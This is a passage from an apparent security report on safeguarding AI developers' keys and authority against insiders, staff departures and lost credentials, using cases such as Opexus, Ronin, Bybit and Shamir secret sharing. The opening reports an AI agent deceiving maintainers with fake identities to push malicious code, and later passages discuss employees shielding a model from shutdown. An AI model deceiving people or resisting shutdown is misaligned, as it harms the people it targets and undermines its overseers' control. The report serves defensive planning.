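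This closely resembles what the complainers did to Collin, except that nobody told the agent to do it. The maintainer may have had an easier decision than Collin, because the agent's effort lasted at most four days and it had no long record of useful work. The case doesn't show whether an agent could keep up a friendly deception for two years, or how many other maintainers would have refused.

AISI lists several reasons for caution. It had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs faulty instructions led agents to believe the challenge could not be solved within the rules. It is also unclear how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The public account comes from AISI itself. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American but says it intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

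AISI found no resulting harm but does not treat this as proof that the safeguards were adequate. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### Blake Lemoine's advocacy for LaMDA

A key holder can also change sides without anyone deceiving or threatening him. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to the company's conversational model LaMDA in 2021 to test whether it would produce discriminatory language. Over the following months he came to believe it was a person with feelings.

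He first shared a document setting out his case with Google executives in April 2022. They looked into it and disagreed. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. A few days later he published a transcript of conversations with the model, and Google dismissed him in July.

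Lemoine defended his actions on moral grounds, arguing that if LaMDA had feelings and wishes, Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google replied that its reviewers had found no evidence that the model was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. Most outside researchers who commented agreed with Google. Because LaMDA was trained on human conversation, it was likely to talk convincingly about fear and loneliness whether or not it felt anything.

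He was probably wrong about LaMDA, but it would be unfair to treat him like someone who sold secrets, because there is no sign that he tampered with the system or acted for money. Whether he still had what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions depends partly on whether LaMDA had any interests to weigh, which was the question in dispute.

Even so, Google had asked someone to test a system and he had become its advocate. The same could happen to an employee who can copy a model's weights or block its shutdown, and screening for greed or foreign contacts would not detect it. A company could ask people who are not responsible for the product's success to hear such an employee's objections, since someone whom nobody takes seriously has more reason to act alone. It also needs to prevent the employee from freeing or protecting the model alone while the dispute continues.

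### Defences that do not depend on resistance

Training people to resist lies and pressure is worthwhile, but an attacker can try many people and needs only a few of them to give in. Some arrangements still work after a key holder has been fooled or won over.

One defence is to confirm a request through a second channel chosen by the person receiving it. An employee who gets a call from the help desk can hang up and ring the number in the company directory. That would have defeated the calls to Twitter's staff, whereas ringing back a number the caller gave would not. A developer should make this compulsory for requests to reset a credential or add a key holder, so that a junior employee doesn't have to decide whether to risk offending someone who sounds senior. Confirmation does nothing against someone like Jia Tan, whose requests for more control really did come from Jia Tan.

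A compulsory delay gives other people time to notice a problem and the key holder time to consult a colleague. Delay protected many Linux users in 2024. Freund warned of the back door just under five weeks after its release, so systems that wait longer than that before adopting new software never received it. A developer could similarly tell the whole team immediately when someone is due to gain access to the weights, then wait a day or two before granting it. The delay is useless if nobody checks for problems during it, and it should never apply to an order to stop a model. Hackenburg and colleagues waited months before following up, so their study doesn't show whether an AI's persuasion wears off within a day.

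The third defence is to give nobody sole authority over a dangerous action. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that cybersecurity specialists drew this lesson from the AISI incident, warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. Adding a second key holder helps only if both must approve the action. When Collin gave Jia Tan the power to publish, XZ Utils had two people in charge, but either could act alone, so an attacker had two people to choose from. Suppose each of two key holders has an independent 5% chance of being won over in a given year. The chance that an attacker gets a change through is nearly 10% if either can release it alone, but 0.25% if both must agree.

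US land-based nuclear missiles had a stricter version of this rule when Abrams wrote. Four officers in two separate control centres had to decide to launch, and any other centre in the squadron could send a command to block the launch. He therefore thought an unauthorised launch was unlikely, even though he believed many unstable people were serving.

The 0.25% figure is too low if the same influence reaches both people. Half the launch officers at one base gave in to the same pressure over test scores. Similarly, two reviewers who ask the same AI model whether a change is safe may both get the same persuasive but wrong answer.

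## What happens to access and authority when the holder leaves

A rule that two people must approve a change works only while both are there. People resign, retire, die and lose their jobs, and a departure can go wrong in several ways. The person leaving may use a credential for one last act, or still have a working one afterwards. If she was the only person who held the key or knew how to use it, the organisation loses a power it needs. The post may also be left empty, or go to someone who is unable or unwilling to use its authority.

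### How quickly key holders turn over

Suppose 20% of key holders leave each year, independently of one another. The chance that a given key holder is still there after three years is 0.8³, or 0.512. The chance that all five members of a group are still there is 0.512⁵, or about one in 28. On average, about 2.6 of the five will remain.

The 20% figure is an illustration, but it isn't extreme. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in January 2024 the median American employee had been with their current employer for 3.9 years.

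If a change needs approval from any three of five people, and each has a 49% chance of leaving within three years, the company could lose the ability to approve changes. If they leave independently and nobody is replaced, there is a 48% chance that fewer than three will remain after three years and about a 3% chance that none will. But departures also come in groups, as when several of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in 2024. If the five always left together, the chance that none would remain would be 49%.

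Replacing people solves this problem, but each replacement requires a handover. Five posts with 20% annual turnover produce about one handover a year. If each handover has a 5% chance of leaving an old credential working, the chance of this happening at least once in ten handovers is about 40%.

### Access that outlasts the job

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh worked on the systems behind Cisco's Webex Teams, a service for video meetings and messages, until he resigned in about April 2018. On 24 September 2018, he entered Cisco's cloud systems without permission and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines (servers simulated in software). He admitted this in a plea agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

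ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that Ramesh, the former engineer, used his key to the Amazon service that hosted Webex machines to delete them. The deletion shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts for up to two weeks. It cost Cisco about $2.4 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx Attack*. A judge sentenced Ramesh to two years in prison and fined him $15,000.

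The court documents do not give a motive, so it is hard to say what his managers could have noticed. But Cisco only needed to cancel the key when he left, whether or not it suspected him. A company can easily miss a key like this if it disables a leaver's main login and assumes that all their other access depends on that login.

A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. Former employees or contractors were responsible in 59% of the cases. Of these people, 48% had been fired and 38% had resigned, so a company that guards only against people it fires will overlook many of them. The study, like other collections of insider cases, can't show what share of leavers do harm, though that share is probably tiny.

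Surveys by companies that sell security products give more alarming numbers. In a 2017 survey by OneLogin, which sold software for managing logins, 20% of respondents said that failing to remove leavers' access had contributed to a data breach. OneLogin had a commercial interest in a high figure, and the respondents were giving their opinion of the cause.

Organisations also forget to revoke permissions they have given each other. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency network Ronin in 2022 used one that should have ended months earlier.

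### Keys kept for too long

A key can also keep working past its planned end date when nobody has left. Microsoft uses signing keys to create digital passes that show its email service who has logged in. Anyone who steals such a key can make passes in other people's names.

In 2023 hackers associated with China used a key from 2016 to reach the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558*. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for business and government accounts too.

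The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated serious breaches, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic system to warn staff when a key was too old. Windows Report's *CSRB accuses Microsoft of neglecting its security systems* adds that Microsoft took no further measures before the attack.

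Microsoft could reasonably have paused rotation for a few weeks to make the process safer. Its mistake was to leave the pause in place for two years without adding another protection, much as OpenAI turned off its filters in 2026 without watching the agents more closely. A pause in rotation needs an end date and someone responsible for meeting it.

Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the board reported, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the stolen copy would have been useless in 2023. The hackers might have stolen its replacement too, but that would have required a second successful theft.

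#### The exposed xAI keys

At xAI, the delay came after someone had noticed the problem. An employee had published a private key on GitHub, and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that anyone could have used it to query xAI's private models. Some of those models seemed designed to work with internal data from Elon Musk's companies.

GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team on 30 April. According to BeyondMachines, the key gave access to about 60 models, and the page containing it disappeared from GitHub soon after this second warning.

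The first warning went to the person who had made the mistake. He may have missed it, misunderstood it or hoped to avoid embarrassment, but there is no public explanation. A company should have an address for such reports that reaches someone who can cancel any key, and staff should know to forward warnings there.

In July 2025 a government employee, Marko Elez, published another xAI key, which gave access to 52 models. The page was promptly deleted, but TechNadu's *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs* reports that the key continued to work. Deleting the page stops new people from finding the key there, but only revoking the key stops people who have already copied it from using it.

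Automatic expiry would help with some of these failures. If keys stopped working after 90 days unless someone renewed them, Ramesh's key would have expired before September and Microsoft's years before the attack. But the first xAI key could still have stayed valid for all 59 days, and an expiry date gives almost no protection against someone who acts within minutes of losing his job.

### Acting on the way out

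On 2 November 2017, Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter said a customer support worker had deactivated it on his last day. The worker, a contractor, later told the news site TechCrunch that it had been a mistake. He said someone had reported the account, and he had started to deactivate it near the end of his final shift but had not expected the deactivation to go through.

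Whether or not this is true, the worker had the same authority to deactivate accounts on his last day as on any other. The incident did little damage because Twitter could restore the account. It would still have been sensible to require a second person's approval before deactivating a head of government's account. The New York Times later reported that Trump's account had received extra protection, which may explain why the people who took over many famous accounts in 2020 did not get his.

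#### The deletions at Opexus

Opexus, a company in Washington, provides software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. On 18 February 2025, it fired twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting after discovering that they had criminal records.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and he tried and failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb told his brother that he was still connected. Muneeb began deleting databases at 4:56 and had deleted about 96 by 5:52, or one every 35 seconds. Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, says that the company had forgotten to lock Muneeb out.

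Opexus admitted that it had handled the dismissals badly. It said it had since retrained its personnel staff and helped customers restore their data, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. It also extended its standard background check to cover ten years instead of seven. The brothers had pleaded guilty to their earlier crimes in June 2015, more than eight years before Opexus hired either of them, so a ten-year check would have found the pleas, as would an internet search for their names.

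Changing the background check does not fix the dismissal process, because any employee might become angry when fired. Opexus could have cancelled both accounts before the meeting began. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) notes that US employers often do this, though it isn't a humane way to tell people they have lost their jobs. Requiring a colleague's approval to delete a live database would have offered protection even with Muneeb's account still open.

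Cancelling the account would not have dealt with everything the brothers had. According to the indictment, Muneeb copied about 1,805 files from his work laptop that evening, after the deletions had ended. He also had a government laptop and a government identity card. Revoking a leaver's own credential also does not disable other people's credentials that he has copied. Muneeb had taken about 5,400 usernames and passwords belonging to members of the public, and prosecutors said he was still using them in December 2025, almost ten months after his dismissal.

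Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, though Sims reports that he later wrote letters from prison trying to withdraw his plea. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out during the hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that prosecutors could use the statement of facts he had signed. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

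That announcement gave 9 September as Sohaib's sentencing date. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a victims' page last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

### When the only key or the knowledge disappears

QuadrigaCX was once Canada's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Gerald Cotten, ran it largely from his laptop. He died suddenly in December 2018, and his widow told a court that she did not know the laptop's password. Customers had about C$215 million on the exchange, and for a time it seemed that most of that money was locked in digital wallets that only Cotten could open.

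In 2020 the Ontario Securities Commission, a financial regulator, concluded instead that most of the missing money was gone before Cotten died. Customers had lost at least C$169 million. About C$115 million of that came from fraudulent trading on his own platform, where he credited himself with money that did not exist and traded it for customers' real assets. He lost another C$28 million of customers' assets by trading on other exchanges, and also spent their money on himself.

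Only one loss appears to have come from a missing key. In February 2019, after Cotten's death, the company accidentally sent 103 bitcoin, then worth about C$470,000 (about 0.3% of the total loss), to wallets it couldn't open. In December 2022 someone moved roughly the same amount out of those wallets, so even that key may not have been lost.

QuadrigaCX therefore shows the danger of sole control better than it shows how much money a lost key can cost, although people often cite it for the latter. Anyone can see a bitcoin balance without a key. After Cotten's death, Ernst & Young, the accounting firm a court had appointed to monitor the company, found that the company's main bitcoin storage wallets had been empty since April 2018, apart from the accidental transfer. While he was alive, no colleague had the job of checking. If a second person had needed to show once a year that she could open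 the wallets and that they held what customers were owed, the company would have had a successor to Cotten and probably would have discovered the fraud during his lifetime.

An organisation can lose knowledge even when it keeps all its keys. When the US government began refurbishing an old nuclear warhead in the 2000s, it needed a material codenamed Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning how to make it took years and cost $69 million.

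An AI developer could lose knowledge in the same way if only one engineer knew how to restore an earlier version of a model and she left. Her colleagues might have every password they needed and still not know which files to restore, or in what order. Written instructions help, but the company finds out whether they are good enough only when someone else tries to follow them.

### Posts with nobody able to act

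On 13 February 2025 the US Department of Energy dismissed staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The Associated Press reported that up to 350 people lost their jobs, some of them at the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart warheads. The department said it had dismissed fewer than 50, mostly in administrative roles. By the next night the agency had reversed all but 28 of the dismissals.

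The agency then had trouble telling people they could return because some had lost access to their work email. NBC News obtained a message in which officials admitted they did not have a good way to reach them. Opexus had left an account open too long, whereas the government cut these people off before checking whether it needed them or could contact them at home.

There is no public evidence that the dismissals left any weapon unguarded. The agency also relies on tens of thousands of contractors, who kept working. But the dismissed staff included people who oversaw those contractors, so some of the work could have continued without anyone checking it.

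A vacancy can last much longer when an office needs several people to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, and it needs two of its three members to decide a case. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had too few members to do so. Its staff continued to prepare cases, and about 3,800 were waiting when the board regained a quorum.

The effect of a vacancy depends on what happens when nobody acts. If a model can't be released without a safety officer's signature, a vacancy delays the release, but if the release goes ahead unless the officer objects, a vacancy removes the safeguard, perhaps without anyone noticing. An officer with the power to stop something therefore needs a deputy who can use that power immediately. Approvals can usually wait for a successor, though a long wait will tempt managers to bypass the signature.

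Filling the post is not always enough. A temporary head of safety may have full authority on paper but believe that her job is to avoid big decisions until the permanent head arrives. She has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but may not be willing to use it. Her managers should tell her, and everyone who takes orders from her, that she can stop a model, even on her first day.

### A handover, step by step

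Suppose the account manager at the hypothetical AI developer is leaving for another job, and only she can remove an organisation from the list of approved users. A sound handover would go roughly like this.

1. The company lists everything she holds, including logins, keys issued by suppliers, shared passwords, devices, badges and the right to approve requests. It should keep this list up to date throughout her employment.
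2. Her manager works out what would become impossible if she disappeared tonight. Her colleagues should try those tasks without her help while she is still there to answer questions.
3. The company appoints a successor and gives him his own credentials. If he used hers, the records could not show which of them had made a change, and the company couldn't cancel her access without cancelling his.
4. The successor uses each power in a harmless test. He might add an imaginary organisation to the list, remove it, and check that its access has really stopped. The people who will receive his instructions also need to know that he now has the authority.
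5. At an agreed time, an administrator cancels all her credentials and ends any session that is already open. Somebody collects her devices and badges.
6. The company changes any shared password or key that she could have copied, and removes her phone number and personal email address from the settings for recovering accounts.
7. Someone other than the administrator tries her old credentials from outside the company's network and confirms that they fail.

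The last step takes a few minutes, and companies can easily skip it because the administrator's screen already shows the account as closed. The screen might be wrong, or the administrator might have closed the wrong account. If Opexus had tested both brothers' logins as soon as it disabled Sohaib's, it would probably have found that Muneeb's still worked, but it would have had only about six minutes to act before he began deleting databases.

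In a hostile dismissal, the company needs to prepare the successor first, then cancel the holder's credentials before or during the dismissal meeting. Preparing a successor secretly is hard if only the holder knows how something works, so the company should share that knowledge long before it has any reason to dismiss her.

Resignations have a different weakness, because the employee knows she is leaving before anyone else does and can copy anything she wants to take before giving notice. When a person with access to model weights resigns, the company should check what she has copied over the past few months as well as what she does in her remaining weeks. It can also remove her most dangerous permissions as soon as she gives notice and leave her email working so she can help with the handover.

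A failed login shows only that one known credential no longer works. The departed employee may still have a key missing from the company's list or a copy of the weights on a drive at home. To find a forgotten key, the company can search its records over the following weeks for anything still running under her name. The search may also find a useful program she set up years ago, which someone needs to take over before its key expires and it stops running.

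## How splitting a key among several people works and fails

If one engineer holds the only key to a company's model weights, the company may lose access to them when she leaves. Giving copies to four colleagues prevents that, but a thief then needs to steal only one of five copies. A threshold scheme reduces both risks by splitting the key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can use the key together, but no smaller group can.

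### Shamir's scheme

Ordinary locks can require several people to open something together, but they are inconvenient. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) borrows a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups can't lack the same key, because together they contain at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

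Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a curve instead. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. In general, *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which is an expression whose highest power of *x* is *k* − 1. When *k* is 3, for example, the polynomial could be 11 + 4*x* + 2*x*². The secret is the constant term, 11 in this example, and the other coefficients are random. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Any *k* holders can work out the curve from their points and read off the secret.

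For example, suppose the secret is 11 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The company picks 4 and 2 at random to form *q*(*x*) = 11 + 4*x* + 2*x*². It also picks a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders, here 13, and gives each holder only the remainder after dividing their value of *q*(*x*) by 13.

| Holder (*x*) | *q*(*x*) | Share (remainder) |
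|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 41 | 2 |
| 4 | 59 | 7 |
| 5 | 81 | 3 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by taking three times holder 1's share, subtracting three times holder 2's and adding holder 3's, which gives 12 − 3 + 2 = 11. Other groups use different multipliers. Holders 3, 4 and 5 compute 10 × 2 − 15 × 7 + 6 × 3 = −67, and adding 78 (6 × 13) gives 11 again.

Holders 1 and 2 alone can work out only that the secret is 9 plus the missing share. That share could be any number from 0 to 12, and so could the secret, so they know no more about it than someone with no shares. This secrecy depends on using remainders. With the original values of 17 and 27, the two holders could work out that the secret was 7 plus twice a whole number, and therefore odd. Real schemes use enormous primes because anyone could guess a secret with only 13 possible values.

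Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key, and a machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices. But the machine briefly holds the whole key, so someone who has tampered with the machine could keep a copy. Many newer systems avoid this by giving each person a separate key and requiring a minimum number of signatures. If that minimum is three, a dishonest person still needs two accomplices.

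### The odds of misuse and lockout

A threshold scheme can fail through misuse, when at least *k* holders are compromised, meaning that someone has stolen their shares or won them over. It can also fail through lockout, when more than *n* − *k* holders are unavailable and too few remain to act. If each holder independently has a chance *p* of being compromised and a chance *u* of being unavailable, the binomial formulas are:

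Misuse = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from *i* = *k* to *n*

Lockout = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *u*ʲ (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding the terms from *j* = *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. In a three-of-five scheme, there are ten ways to choose three compromised holders, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five.

The table uses invented but not absurd figures: a 5% chance that a given holder is compromised during a year, and a 10% chance that he is ill, unreachable or missing his share when the company needs him.

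| Holders needed | Misuse in a year | Lockout when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring all five people seems very secure, but four times in ten at least one of them is missing when the key is needed. Requiring any three of the five does tolerably well on both security and availability. Shamir favoured this pattern, with *n* equal to 2*k* − 1, because the key survives the loss of *k* − 1 shares, and thieves who steal *k* − 1 of the others still can't rebuild it.

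The threshold also determines how many people must refuse to block an action. Three must refuse under three of five, but only one under five of five. Shamir warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group. Sometimes the company wants a veto, though, and a lockout does much less harm if it only delays a decision than if it destroys the last copy of something.

### How the odds change over ten years

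The misuse figures cover one year, but a company may keep a key for longer. An attacker can collect shares slowly if nobody notices that holders are compromised or replaces their shares. A 5% yearly risk gives each holder a 40% chance of being compromised within ten years. The chance that at least three of the five are compromised is about 8% after five years and 32% after ten.

If every year began with all earlier thefts undone, the ten-year figure would be about 1.2%. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposes a way to get close to this. At regular intervals, the holders jointly create new shares of the same secret and erase the old ones, without having to rebuild the secret.

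In the example above, the holders could agree on a random curve whose constant term is zero, such as 2*x* + *x*², and add its values to their shares. The five shares change from 4, 1, 2, 7 and 3 to 7, 9, 4, 5 and 12. The first three still give the secret, since 21 − 27 + 4 = −2, and adding 13 makes 11. But a thief who stole the first two shares before the change and the third after it would get 12 − 3 + 4 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 0 instead of 11. To learn the secret, he has to steal three shares between one refresh and the next.

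More frequent refreshing leaves him less time. If the same yearly risk is spread evenly over the months, refreshing every month would reduce the ten-year chance of misuse to about 0.009%. But the holders must erase their old shares, including any in backups, because three old shares still reveal the secret. If someone has ever obtained the complete secret, new shares of it don't help, and the company has to change the secret itself.

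Refreshing the shares does not protect against a disloyal holder, because she receives a new share along with everyone else. If every compromise in the example were an unnoticed change of loyalty, the ten-year risk would be 32% no matter how often the company refreshed them.

The remedy for disloyalty is to replace people, and refreshing the shares makes replacement more effective. In Shamir's original scheme, a person who leaves still has a usable share until she makes it inaccessible even to herself, and a company can't easily check that she has done so. If the remaining holders refresh their shares without her, her old share becomes useless unless she can combine it with enough other old shares. But staff turnover already forces frequent handovers, and scheduled replacements add more.

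### One event that reaches every holder

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. We can relax that assumption by adding a 1% chance each year of a common-cause failure that compromises all five at once, such as a flaw in software they all use or an order from an executive none of them dares to refuse.

The common cause raises the yearly chance of misuse under three of five from 0.12% to 1.11%, and accounts for nine-tenths of the new total. Requiring all five holders would reduce the chance of misuse only to 1.00%, and the chance of a lockout would still be 41%. Over ten years, with the shares refreshed annually, the chance of misuse under three of five is 10.6% instead of 1.2%. Refreshing them monthly would hardly help, because the common cause alone creates a 9.6% chance of misuse over that period.

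Halving the chance of the common cause would cut the yearly total for three of five to about 0.6%, while making every holder individually incorruptible would leave it at 1%. A company with money to spend on a threshold scheme should therefore probably make the holders more different from one another before adding more of them. For example, it could choose holders who have different managers, use different devices and live in different places.

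Nobody has good data for the 1% figure, and the true value will vary between companies. When all five holders must take part, the formula gives about one chance in 3.2 million of misuse in a year. But quoting that number as the real risk assumes that an event reaching all five holders is even rarer, which would be hard to support with evidence.

Common causes can produce lockouts too. Five shares in five safes offer little protection against a fire if the safes are in one building.

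### The cryptologists' lost election

In October and November 2025, members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, voted online to fill seven posts. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result. The IACR had set the threshold at all three parts, so the result could not be decrypted if any one was lost.

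One of the trustees, Moti Yung, lost his share. The association could not recover the result and cancelled the election, calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", as Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Yung is one of the four inventors of the refreshing method described above, so he did not lack expertise. Refreshing could not have helped him because the scheme needed all three shares, and the other two trustees did not have enough information to make him a new one.

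The association wanted to prevent any two trustees from learning the result or reading individual votes on their own. heise online's *WTF* suggests that cryptographers saw collusion as a much greater danger than locking themselves out. If each trustee had a 2% chance of losing a key, the count had a 5.9% chance of failing, so an annual election run this way would fail about once every 17 years.

For the second vote, the association announced a two-of-three threshold and written instructions for looking after the keys. Yung resigned as a trustee. Assuming the same 2% figure, the new threshold reduces the chance of a failed count to about 0.12%. But the association abandoned its original aim, because two trustees can now collude. If each trustee also had an independent 2% chance of being willing to cheat, the chance that enough of them would be willing would rise from one in 125,000 to about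 one in 840.

A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) proposed requiring any three of five trustees' keys instead. Two colluding trustees still couldn't decrypt the votes, and the count would survive two lost keys. On the same assumptions, the chances of a failed count and of successful collusion would each be about one in 13,000. The association would have to find two more trustees.

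Software may have limited the association's choice. Speakers on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) said that Helios, the voting system it used, did not yet support a two-of-three count, though they thought modified versions did.

The mistake was embarrassing but did little harm. Nobody took office on a false result, and members could vote again in a second election that ran until 20 December. A company that lost the only key to its encrypted model weights might have no comparable way to recover.

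### Ronin's nine signatures

The Ronin network held cryptocurrency for players of the online game Axie Infinity. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. On 23 March 2022, thieves withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Together these were worth more than $600 million.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the thieves deceived one of its employees and used his access to reach all four. They needed one more signature. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, and the Axie DAO, an organisation of people involved in the game, had let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says the arrangement ended in December but nobody withdrew the permission. The thieves therefore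 got the DAO's signature through Sky Mavis.

The network had lost much of its protection before the thieves arrived. If nine validators were independent and each had a 5% yearly risk of compromise, the chance of at least five being compromised in a year would be about one in 30,000. But one break-in at Sky Mavis could compromise four validators together. If the company as a whole and each of the other five validators had a 5% risk, the chance of misuse would be about one in 88. Once Sky Mavis could also obtain the DAO's signature, a break-in at the company alone was enough, which raised the chance to one in 20.

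Shamir had described a scheme that deliberately lets one person act alone, in which a company's president holds three shares and can sign a cheque without anyone else. Sky Mavis had ended up able to act alone in a system that was supposed to let no one do so.

Ronin initially blamed the small number of validators and increased it from nine to 11, with a long-term goal of more than 100. Adding validators helps only if it increases the number of separate organisations an attacker has to break into. A hundred validators would offer little protection if Sky Mavis controlled 51 of them and a majority could approve withdrawals.

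The network also raised its threshold from five to eight of nine, so that someone who controlled Sky Mavis's four validators and the DAO's could no longer approve withdrawals. This made it more likely that too few validators would be available to approve legitimate ones. Sky Mavis had chosen five because some of the computers failed to keep up with the network. If each validator independently had a 10% chance of being unavailable, withdrawals would stall about 0.09% of the time under five of nine and 23% of the time under eight of nine.

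Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days, until a user reported that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. An alarm might have come too late to stop this theft, since the thieves took everything in two transactions. Ronin's plan to require that a person be involved in very large withdrawals would have had a better chance of stopping it, if that person didn't rely on the same compromised systems.

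### Three honest signers at Bybit

Thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing or borrowing anybody's key. On the night of 21 February 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, logged on to approve what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him they had been hacked, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025). The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and blamed North Korea.

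The transfer needed at least three signers, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025). All were authorised, and there is no sign that any was disloyal. But they viewed what they were signing through an outside supplier's software, which the attackers had altered. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the software showed a legitimate transaction with the intended destination, while the money was going to the thieves.

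If three signers each had an independent 5% chance of approving a bad transfer, all three would approve it about once in 8,000 attempts. When they all see the same convincing false display, the chance that all three approve is close to the chance that one does. A fourth signer using the same software would probably approve the transfer too.

The signers could also have checked the transfer on the separate hardware devices that held their keys, but Communications of the ACM reports an expert's view that they approved it without checking its full details there. Such an independent check is of little use if the signer can't read the details. Zhou said that a transfer of this kind "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code", in remarks quoted by American Banker, and that he had not checked the code fully.

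It would have been safer for one signer to use a different supplier's software to translate the transaction into plain words and read the destination aloud to the others. This would have taken only a few minutes, which is little time for a transfer of this size. The company could also have delayed its largest transfers, or moved the money in smaller amounts and checked that the first one had arrived. Zhou has said he regrets not acting sooner to strengthen the company's defences (Oman Observer, 2025).

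### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

One threshold scheme has worked in public since 2010. When a computer looks up a web address, it can check a chain of digital signatures to make sure the answer is genuine. The chain ends in a root key, which the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages. About four times a year, ICANN staff meet volunteers from around the world at a site in California or Virginia to use the key.

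Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three of them must take part before anyone can use the root key there. Seven other people hold shares for restoring the key from a backup if ICANN loses the equipment at both sites, and five of them are needed to restore it.

The two thresholds suit their different purposes. ICANN needs the key every few months, so a lockout would soon cause trouble. If each volunteer has a 10% chance of being unavailable, three of seven fails about 0.02% of the time. Five of seven, the threshold for restoring the key, fails about 2.6% of the time, but a restoration should rarely be needed. The higher threshold also makes it much harder for dishonest holders to restore the key secretly. If each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, misuse is about 600 times less likely under five of seven than under three of seven.

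The volunteers are only part of the protection, because three corrupt volunteers would still have to get past ICANN's staff, locked rooms and safes. The ceremonies follow a published script, and ICANN streams them online, so people would also be watching.

In February 2020, a lock on one of the safes in California failed shortly before a ceremony, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. More volunteers would not have helped, because the broken lock stopped all of them at once. A calculation that considered only people would have missed this risk. Internet users were unaffected because the existing signatures were valid for several more weeks, and ICANN could have used a second site if the drilling had failed. The election and the two thefts had no comparable margin for error.

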